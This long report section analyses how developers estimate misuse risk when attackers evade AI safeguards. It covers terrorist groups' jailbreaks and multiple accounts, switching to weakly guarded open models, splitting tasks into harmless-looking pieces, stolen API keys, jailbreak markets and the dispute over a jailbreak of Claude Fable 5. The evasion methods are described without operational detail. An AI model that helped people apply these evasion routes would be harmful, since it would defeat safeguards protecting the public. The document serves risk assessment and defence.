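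**Boko Haram.** Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied an organised group instead of individual accounts. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she says she interviewed former members of the Nigerian terrorist group in summer 2025 and early 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 interviews with 27 people and found that both main factions used AI for weapons support, planning and post-mission reviews.

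These attackers were persistent as an organisation. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that they had specialised AI units and internal training. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) recounts how they worked around safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts. These accounts don't include the number of hours the attackers needed, but they do show that an organisation can learn a technique once and teach it to many members, who then need far less time than a novice working alone.

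The study is weaker evidence about current safeguards. The interviewees were last involved in 2024, before developers added many of their current protections for dangerous topics. Former members may also misremember or exaggerate, and Juelich did not measure how much AI added to what the group could already do. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* notes that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said it had considered mass-casualty weapons. The study therefore does not show that the same methods would have obtained help with biology from a well-guarded model.

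### Switching to a weaker model

Unlike a red team, which has to attack the model it was hired to test, an attacker can use any model that helps. In a New York Times article quoted on the link blog skybrian, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman described groups as "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid guardrails.

Alternative models often have much weaker safeguards. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) sent 1,849 prompts to six models for the data company Scale AI. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful and usable answer to 44 percent of them, while the two best closed models did so for less than 1 percent. Each prompt was a single message, so the test measured how readily the models comply, not how long evasion takes. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro against low-skill attacks,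 and 98 to 100 percent succeeded in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. Even among hosted models, the safeguards of two of the four on FAR.AI's leaderboard were broken for under $300 each.

A weaker model helps an attacker only if it can do the task. An article in Lawfare describes a low-skill attacker who broke into systems with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that an open model on the attacker's own computer could now do the same work. That is plausible for routine hacking, but for the hardest tasks, the newest hosted models may still offer help that open ones cannot. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated from outside data that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

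Extending the worked example shows how switching affects the risk estimate. As before, attackers make 10 attempts a year, with 0.25 expected successes if they have an unguarded model and 0.125 if safeguards double their working time. The extended example adds a slightly less capable open-weight model with no effective safeguards, with an assumed 0.2 expected successes a year for attackers who use it.

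Attackers who know this will use the open model, so the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year, not the developer's estimate of 0.125. The red team's measurements were correct, but they overstated the obstacle to harm because attackers could avoid the developer's safeguards. The measurements still help show how much risk the developer's own model adds. It adds none beyond the open model while its safeguards hold, but if they fail, expected successes rise from 0.2 to 0.25 a year, so the safeguards prevent 0.05 successes a year.

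In this example, safeguards that make work take 1.25 times as long are already enough to make the hosted model no more useful to attackers than the open one. Stronger safeguards prevent no further harm from attackers who are free to switch. When the developer releases a more capable model, its advantage over open models grows, and stronger safeguards can again prevent more harm. That advantage shrinks as open models catch up, so the developer has to update the comparison along with its red-team results.

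Attackers can use more than one model. Oathout and colleagues note that attackers divide a job into pieces that each look harmless. An attacker can also send the few openly harmful questions to an open model and everything else to the stronger hosted one, which then provides most of its help without any evasion. In the worked example, the hosted model could add close to the full 0.05 successes a year even though its safeguards never failed.

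A red team that works only on questions the model should refuse will not notice this. Clymer and colleagues let testers use other AI models, so their method could in principle detect it, but the grader would also credit the hosted model with answers that came from elsewhere. The developer should have testers record the source of each part of an answer, and run the same tasks with only the other models for comparison.

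Attackers who switch models also distort the monitoring data. If a developer strengthens its safeguards and flagged misuse falls by half, some attackers may have given up, or they may be using a competitor's model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models. Its data therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do, since they have good reason to avoid a company that watches them. Developers could more easily tell whether attackers had quit or switched if they compared their misuse counts with one another before and after one of them made a major change.

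### Stolen access and the price of a jailbreak

Some attackers get around bans by using other people's accounts. Anthropic describes a criminal supply chain in which thieves collect API keys and login sessions and sell them through brokers. Fraudulent resellers use each stolen key until its allowance runs out and then replace it, so a ban does little more than briefly interrupt their customers' access.

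An attacker who uses a stolen key still faces the model's refusal training, and usually the same classifiers as other users. The exception is an account with special permissions. Anthropic reports that some groups target AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to reach restricted models. If they succeeded, they could get a model with looser safeguards without finding a jailbreak, and the effort required would depend on how well the account holder protected its access. A red team that only sends prompts to the public model does not measure that effort.

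The developer could check red-team estimates against prices on these markets, provided it knows what each price covers. An attacker may need both a stolen key, whose price helps estimate the cost of replacing a banned account, and a jailbreak, whose price helps estimate the cost of getting past refusals and classifiers.

A jailbreak can be hard to find and still sell at a low price. Suppose an expert spends 100 hours on one, at the $94 an hour that AISI's best-paid ordinary staff earn. The work costs $9,400, which a seller can recover by charging 20 customers $470 each. The red team's estimate of 100 hours would be right for the first finder but far too high for a novice who buys a copy. In the uplift model, the developer would use the 100 hours to estimate how soon a jailbreak appears. For each buyer, it would use the $470 price plus the time it takes to find a seller.

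Advertised prices are also unreliable. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. A jailbreak seller can cheat in the same way, and the buyer can't go to court. To find out whether a jailbreak works, the developer would have to buy it and test it, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. A high asking price may reflect hard work, few sellers or the risk of arrest, and if nobody pays it, it isn't evidence of what a jailbreak costs.

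Changes in price are also ambiguous. If a jailbreak becomes cheaper, more people may have found it, or a patch may have made it nearly worthless. Repeated purchases of working jailbreaks would help distinguish these explanations. If their price stayed far below the red team's cost, even after allowing for many buyers, the developer would have good reason to think its red team was slower than the sellers.

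### Fear, mistakes and giving up

Most of these routes make evasion easier for an attacker than for the red team. Mistakes, impatience and fear of arrest make it harder.

Some attackers are careless. One ShinyHunters affiliate left the address of a server and several access codes exposed. Errors like these help investigators connect accounts and can end a campaign early. But careful attackers are less likely to appear in a threat report, so the documented cases probably make attackers look more careless than they are.

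Attackers who fear detection may hide their activity instead of stopping. The lone hacktivist mixed requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners, which made the campaign harder to notice. A red team with authorised accounts never spends time on such concealment, so the developer should add that time to the evasion cost curve if it can estimate it.

A refusal can also reduce harm even when the attacker neither gives up nor breaks through. The propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator settled for a story with anonymous sources. The refusal probably delayed the operator by only minutes, so it would add almost nothing to a measure of evasion time, but it kept those people out of that text.

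A developer can look for signs that attackers give up by using its logs to count how many users try again after one, five or twenty refusals. These counts can mislead because some of the refused users may not be attackers. Suppose the model refuses dangerous requests from 1,000 accounts, each belonging to a different person, and 900 of those people never try again. If all 1,000 were attackers, 90 percent of the attackers gave up. But if 880 of those who stopped were students or curious users, only 120 people were attackers, and 20 of them, or 17 percent, gave up.

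The difference greatly affects the risk estimate. In the original worked example, with no open model to switch to, safeguards that double working time leave an uplift of 0.1 successes a year if every attacker persists. If those who give up continue without AI, the uplift is 0.01 when 90 percent of attackers give up and about 0.083 when 17 percent do. The same log fits both figures until reviewers work out who the 900 were.

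To measure deterrence, a developer could block every dangerous request but show some users an ordinary refusal and others a warning that the company may report serious cases to the police. If fewer of the warned users tried again, the warning had some effect. The developer would still need to look for the same people under new accounts, and it would not see those who had moved to another company's model.

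## Expert estimates of attackers and harm

A developer can learn much about evasion from its logs and red teams. The uplift model's other inputs (attempts per year, the time attackers will invest, their chance of success and the damage per success) come mostly from experts, who have more evidence about some threats than others. Anterola and colleagues point out that a panel on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident data, whereas a panel on biological weapons has to reason about attacks that have never happened.

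### Attempts per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic with a known virus. It multiplies the number of people with the necessary money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. The table gives some of the central values. Its last column is the product of the two before it and corresponds to *a* in the uplift model.

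| Group | Could make the virus in a laboratory | People worldwide | Would try each year, per million | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 20% | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| People with a science or engineering degree | 1% | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Others | 0.1% | 200 million | 0.01 | 2 |

The total is about 2.6 attempts a year. Biologists make fewer than 2 percent of them but account for roughly 70 percent of the expected successes. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' method is not a biologist, so a developer that follows it has to take both the number of attempts and the success rates from the other two groups.

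Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make the virus and also helps with planning the attack. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent. Part of the rise comes from assuming that better odds would tempt more people, doubling attempts to 5.2 a year. If the number of attempts stayed fixed, as in the uplift model, the risk would rise four- or fivefold instead of sevenfold. Righetti regards the share of people who would try as one of the inputs with the weakest evidence.

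Incident data are of limited help. Murray and colleagues estimate that 10 criminal groups (plausible range 1 to 40) carry out one particular kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms, and that each makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). They start with about 700 crews that rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assume that about a third of these crews are the right size, that 40 percent of those attack small and medium-sized firms, that 40 percent of that group both encrypt and steal data, and that 29 percent of the crews still left get in through software flaws. An error in any of these shares changes the estimate proportionally.

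### How long attackers persist

Righetti also estimated how many would-be attackers keep going, using terrorist case studies, research on how terrorists prepare and a forecasting survey. As a sanity check, Righetti compared the results with how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. The table gives each figure as a share of the would-be attackers who put in at least one month.

| Time invested | Still trying, Righetti's estimate (90% range) | Still trying, forecasting survey |
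|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% (20–60%) | 35% |
| 6 months | 16% (7–40%) | 15% |
| 12 months | 8% (2–30%) | 5% |
| 24 months | 4% (1–20%) | 1% |

The sources diverge most at the bottom of the table, where the case studies suggest that 5 to 25 percent are still trying after two years. How much this matters depends on the success curve. If the chance of success grows linearly with time, only the average duration matters. With durations capped at 24 months, the average is about 3 months at the low end of Righetti's range and 9 at the high end, a threefold difference. But if nobody can succeed in less than two years, the same range makes a twentyfold difference.

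The tail also determines how much a given evasion effort reduces successful attacks. Suppose an attacker needs 12 months with an unguarded model, and safeguards double this to 24. On the survey's figures, the share of attackers who persist long enough falls from 5 to 1 percent, so the safeguards prevent four fifths of the successes. At the high end of Righetti's range, the same red-team result corresponds to a fall from 30 to 20 percent, so the safeguards prevent only a third.

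### Damage per success

Righetti estimates 2.5 million deaths from an engineered epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on the record of natural epidemics. Most of the historical estimates in the report imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces this to between 0.4 and 1.1 million, so much of D depends on extremely rare events.

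Wide ranges create another problem for anybody comparing the result with a threshold. Righetti's median estimate without the AI scenario is 2,000 deaths a year, with a 90 percent range from 146 to 35,000. A threshold for expected harm applies to the mean, which is higher. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(35,000/146)/3.29 ≈ 1.67

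The mean is then 8,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. A developer that multiplies the inputs' medians together will understate expected harm, even if every median is right.

### How panels produce their numbers

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their ransomware estimates, and nine took part. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. Each expert had to give up to 50 sets of answers per round.

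To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew every input from that person's ranges. This method keeps each expert's estimates together, and the final spread includes both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the stated number without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the stated number.

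Experts can agree on an estimate and still be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on good practice in AI risk modeling and lists the validation of risk models among the open questions.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

Some studies ask experts for the overall risk instead of its components. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the figure for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and for several protective measures. These are some of the experts' median answers:

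| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The protective measures remove about nine tenths of the increase. This reduction doesn't show what safeguards achieve alone, because the 0.4 percent figure also assumes DNA screening and a requirement that companies keep the weights of leading models private. It also doesn't help a developer decide whether seven hours of evasion effort is enough, because the condition included safeguards without specifying how hard they are to evade.

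The medians in the middle two rows are also hard to reconcile, because the experts associated more risk with a good score on a written test than with half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus. They may have taken the score as a sign of wider abilities, or they may not have compared the two questions.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 was therefore 1.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent by the time the study came out.

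In a later survey that accompanied the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak, this time also counting one that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

### Uplift trials as a check on the experts

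Before the trial's results were known, the same survey asked forecasters what percentage of novices with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks. The median forecast was 27 percent, and the true figure was 5.2 percent. Superforecasters predicted 16 percent and virologists 40 percent. The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, though with only 17 of them this could be partly chance. The uplift model's p_pre is a forecast of the same kind, so a developer that relies on specialists to estimate it could get a figure several times too high.

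After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. The answers also moved closer together. The forecasters had seen one another's estimates by then, so some of this may be conformity.

A trial like this is the best available evidence for the success curves, because random assignment separates the effect of AI from the skill of the people who use it. But it covers only one stage of an attack, since the organisers supplied all the materials and participants did not have to hide from the police. In Righetti's calculation, a science graduate has a 1 percent chance of success in the laboratory, then roughly a one-in-three chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, and then a one-in-five chance that the release starts an epidemic. The overall chance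 of starting an epidemic is therefore less than 0.1 percent. A developer that used the laboratory rate as p_pre and the deaths from an epidemic as D would overstate the risk about fifteenfold.

The trial's short length is also a limit, because the most persistent attackers may pose most of the risk. But Righetti argues that since most would-be attackers stop within months, AI would have to help those people succeed quickly to raise the overall success rate by much. An eight-week trial is better suited to detecting such quick successes.

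Forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. The earlier panel badly misjudged the virology test, so these forecasts are a poor substitute for rerunning the trial with current models.

### Which inputs matter most

The inputs can be compared using the earlier worked example, which has 10 attempts a year, $1 billion of damage per success, and safeguards that double the working time by adding four hours to every request. The threshold is $150 million a year.

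| Change to one input | Yearly uplift |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| Evasion takes 8 hours per request | $58 million |
| Evasion takes 2 hours per request | $142 million |
| One attempt in ten lasts 12 weeks instead of 4 | $108 million |
| One attempt in ten lasts 40 weeks instead of 4 | $136 million |
| 100 attempts a year | $1 billion |
| $100 million of damage per success | $10 million |

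Uplift is proportional to both attempts and damage, so a tenfold disagreement about either changes it tenfold. Halving or doubling the red team's time has a much smaller effect. Even if the safeguards failed completely, uplift would rise only to $225 million.

The estimated number of attempts can therefore determine the result before the red team starts work. With one attempt a year, the developer could release the model with no safeguards. With 10, safeguards would have to make all work take 1.4 times as long, and with 100, more than six times as long. Choosing the highest plausible number to be safe leads to the false alarms discussed earlier.

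### The level of risk and changes in it

A developer can estimate changes in risk better than its absolute level. If the time the red team needs per request falls from four hours to two, uplift rises by 42 percent, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000 and however much harm a success causes. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend using their results to compare risks and set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

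Estimates of how much AI increases biological risk agree more closely than estimates of the risk itself. Righetti's central figures imply a sevenfold increase. Medians from eleven reviewers of the report, six subject experts and five superforecasters, imply a sixfold increase, and those from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a fivefold increase for the virology test. The reviewers' estimates of the risk itself, however, spanned two orders of magnitude, and their estimates of expected deaths spanned three. The agreement on the increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft, Righetti had used the Institute's survey, and the estimates were for different AI capabilities. The six subject experts' estimates alone imply only a threefold increase.

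Estimates of changes in risk also depend partly on expert judgement. Attempts and damage cancel out of the comparison, but the time attackers will invest does not. In the earlier example, doubling the working time could prevent either a third or four fifths of the successes, depending on the estimate of attackers' time.

A more serious objection is that the other inputs change while the model is in use. Righetti expects a more helpful model to attract more attackers, and Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within a few months. Damage can change as fast. According to figures that Murray and colleagues cite, the average payment to crews using the LockBit ransomware fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after a police operation against the service. If attempts double while evasion effort stays level, the risk doubles, but a developer that tracks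 only its red team's results will not see the increase.

The threshold is also an absolute level, so a developer that knows only that risk has risen by 42 percent cannot tell whether it has crossed the threshold. The developer can make the experts' task easier by calculating how many attempts a year would bring uplift to the threshold, then asking them only whether the true number is higher or lower. In the worked example, with safeguards that double the working time, each attempt adds $10 million of expected harm, so uplift reaches the threshold at 15 attempts a year. If evasion time per request halves, uplift reaches it at between 10 and 11. The developer can update this break-even number as new red-team results come in.

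Experts can sometimes tell which side of the threshold the developer is on. If they are confident that there are fewer than five attempts a year, the developer is below the threshold in both cases. But if their range runs from 1 to 40, as Murray and colleagues' does for the number of ransomware groups, both break-even numbers fall well inside it, and more red-teaming will not show which side the developer is on.

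## How developers responded to evasions reported after release

Even an accurate estimate of misuse risk prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Within days, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have got past its safeguards, researchers at Amazon found a way around them, and the US government issued an order that took the model offline.

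### What the tests had shown before launch

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. According to the system card, most of those hours were spent attacking a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. This was a public contest on Gray Swan's Arena. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equated to roughly 1,000 hours, and had found two jailbreaks that each worked only on a specific task. A smaller private contest tested Fable 5 itself and drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

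If each submission took as long as an attempt in the public contest, the private contest took about 20 hours of work. Finding no universal jailbreak in 20 hours cannot rule out a rate of one every seven hours. The submissions may have taken much longer, but most of the evidence behind the 1,000-hour figure still concerned another model. Participants also could not automate their attacks.

Other testers had made some progress. Within a few hours, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that drew answers to single harmful questions about hacking. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole attack. AISI warned that these times came from a compressed test in an unfamiliar setting and did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak until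 it could use Opus 4.8, running behind Fable's safeguards, to exploit a browser flaw.

Anthropic therefore knew at launch that partial jailbreaks existed. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to "move quickly" if a universal jailbreak became public. In the worked example, a one-off delay of five eight-hour days prevents only a tenth of the expected successes. Novices would need longer than experts, but with a barrier of this size, much of the protection still has to come from detecting and fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic made the same point in its launch announcement, which described the goal as making jailbreaks take enough time and effort that they could be caught before anyone used them at scale.

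### A claim that Anthropic rejected

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had not broken its safety systems. Pliny had gotten the model to continue despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. But the classifiers that cover the most dangerous topics run separately from the model, so getting past its refusals does not disable them. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, which may have produced some of the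 answers.

The distinction affects measurements of evasion effort, because a tester who counts any answer on a forbidden topic would record an evasion time close to zero for Fable 5. The grading that Clymer and colleagues propose would give general information a very low score. Anthropic's objection is therefore reasonable, although the company was judging a claim against its own product, and SecurityWeek reports no independent assessment of the screenshots.

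Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. This review was possible because Anthropic had begun requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days. It almost always deletes the data after that, so if it learns of a private jailbreak six weeks after the first use, the records from the first 12 days will usually be gone.

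### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The Amazon finding had far greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had obtained information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

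On Friday, the Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic would need a licence to supply either model abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

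The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly". A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

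A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Amodei argued in later calls that the bypass was narrow. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion.

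The government gave different accounts of what would end the order. Sacks said it would end once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. If the official was right, Anthropic could not have ended the order by repairing the model.

### How serious was the finding?

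Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the company restored access, gives a very different account. It says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

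Anthropic's account is more specific than the officials' and easier for others to check. It also has some independent support from Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. According to Willison (2026), she regarded what Amazon had obtained as ordinary bug fixing. If she is right, the finding gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, and a running estimate of the risk from Fable 5 should have barely changed.

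On 26 June the government eased the controls by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, though Anthropic does not say how much more often. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that defenders often have to overcorrect in this way to keep up with powerful attacks. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

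Anthropic responded quickly. It cut off access about a day after Amazon's warning and announced a repair 19 days after the warning, well within the one-month grace period in the 2025 proposal. But nobody had compared the risk with a threshold, and hundreds of millions of people lost access over a finding that appears minor on the public evidence. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases, which is plausible because every current model has narrow jailbreaks.

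The government had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic needed time to show that other models could do the same things, and officials could not have known this on the first evening. If the jailbreak had been as broad as they feared, waiting two weeks for an analysis would have been dangerous. Officials and the company would have been better off if they had agreed beforehand on what evidence justifies a pause and who assesses it. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 27 June, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration for a fixed review process to replace case-by-case decisions.

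A narrower restriction might also have been enough. The kind of rehearsal before release that Clymer and colleagues suggest might have shown Anthropic that it could not restrict one group of users without cutting off all of them.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft the cybersecurity severity scale mentioned earlier, which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

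- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it.

The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if a repair will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

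*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

A jailbreak's rating can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same result would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

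The scale reduces the June dispute to whether other available models could do what Fable 5 did, which testers can check. If they could, the Amazon finding was CJS-0. If the finding had opened the model's full hacking abilities, it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. This is better than two sides arguing over whether something counts as a jailbreak. It also suits Anthropic, because its main argument in June is now the rule that stops the scoring. That is less worrying because Amazon helped draft the scale, but someone other than the developer should still choose the comparison models.

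Anthropic has said less about what it will do at each level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to begin putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The redeployment announcement sets no time limit for repairs.

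### One rating per finding or one estimate of risk

A reviewer can produce a severity rating much faster than a risk estimate. The reviewer has to understand the jailbreak and try the same tasks on other models, but does not need to know how many attackers there are or how long they persist. Ratings also work for fast or varied cyberattacks, which the uplift model is poorly suited to. Officials had about a day between Amazon's warning and the order, which might have been enough time for a rough rating but not for a new risk estimate.

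The arithmetic of the scale is more sensible than it may look. Adding scores usually makes little sense when the underlying quantities multiply, as they do in the uplift model. But if each score is roughly the logarithm of a factor, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the factors:

log(A × B × C) = log A + log B + log C

The result is a crude measure of how much one jailbreak could contribute to risk, without the number of attackers.

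Ratings do not show how several findings add up. In the worked example with the weaker safeguards, uplift is $100 million a year and the threshold is $150 million. A universal jailbreak that attackers use in one attempt in ten adds $12.5 million. Five such jailbreaks, each used in a different tenth of the attempts, would raise uplift to $162.5 million, which is over the threshold, although none would exceed it alone. Under the draft scale, reviewers can raise a rating when findings are worse in combination, but they would need something like the uplift model to know when the total is too high.

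A running estimate can also rise when there is no new jailbreak to rate, and a developer that only rated findings would miss the increase. In the example, uplift rises from $100 million to $142 million if better tools halve the time that evasion takes per request.

Developers should use both the rating, which is a better guide to what staff should do today, and the running estimate, which is a better guide to whether the deployment as a whole is still acceptable. They should recalculate the estimate as soon as any finding receives a high rating.

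### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic used the four axes in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This finding covers only the top of the scale, so it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. On an internal test with an automated attacker, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

Anthropic also narrowed what it forbids. It now allows the source-code searches mentioned earlier, but still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which are more often an attacker's technique. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would therefore be permitted on the newer model. In August, Anthropic also relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a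 weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

Changes to what a developer permits may be sensible, but they make evasion effort harder to compare over time. When a developer permits more, testers have fewer forbidden answers to obtain, so the number of evasions can fall even if the safeguards have not improved. The developer should apply the new definition of a forbidden answer to its old test results before comparing them with new ones.

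The results of Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 depend heavily on how an evasion is defined. In roughly 74 hours, its testers found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible evasions. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. Four of the sessions still ended with a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

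A tester who counts forbidden answers would find no evasions, while one who counts completed attacks to which Fable 5.1 contributed would find four. The second count is closer to the right input for the uplift model if Fable 5.1 made a difference. Anthropic expects that the weaker models would have done about as well alone, which it could check by giving them the same tasks without Fable's help.

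### How long other repairs took

Few cases have public dates for both the report and the repair. The table compares Fable 5 with cases at two other companies.

| Case | Report | Response | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Amazon warned US officials on 11 June 2026 | Anthropic suspended access on 12 June and announced a new classifier on 30 June | At most 19 days from the warning |
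| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI found a universal jailbreak in April 2026 | OpenAI updated its safeguards several times | Unknown |
| xAI | A researcher emailed a universal jailbreak in October 2025 | An automated reply | Unknown |

OpenAI responded with a series of updates, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Updates alone are therefore weak evidence that a problem was fixed. A developer also needs someone to attack the updated system and record how long it holds up.

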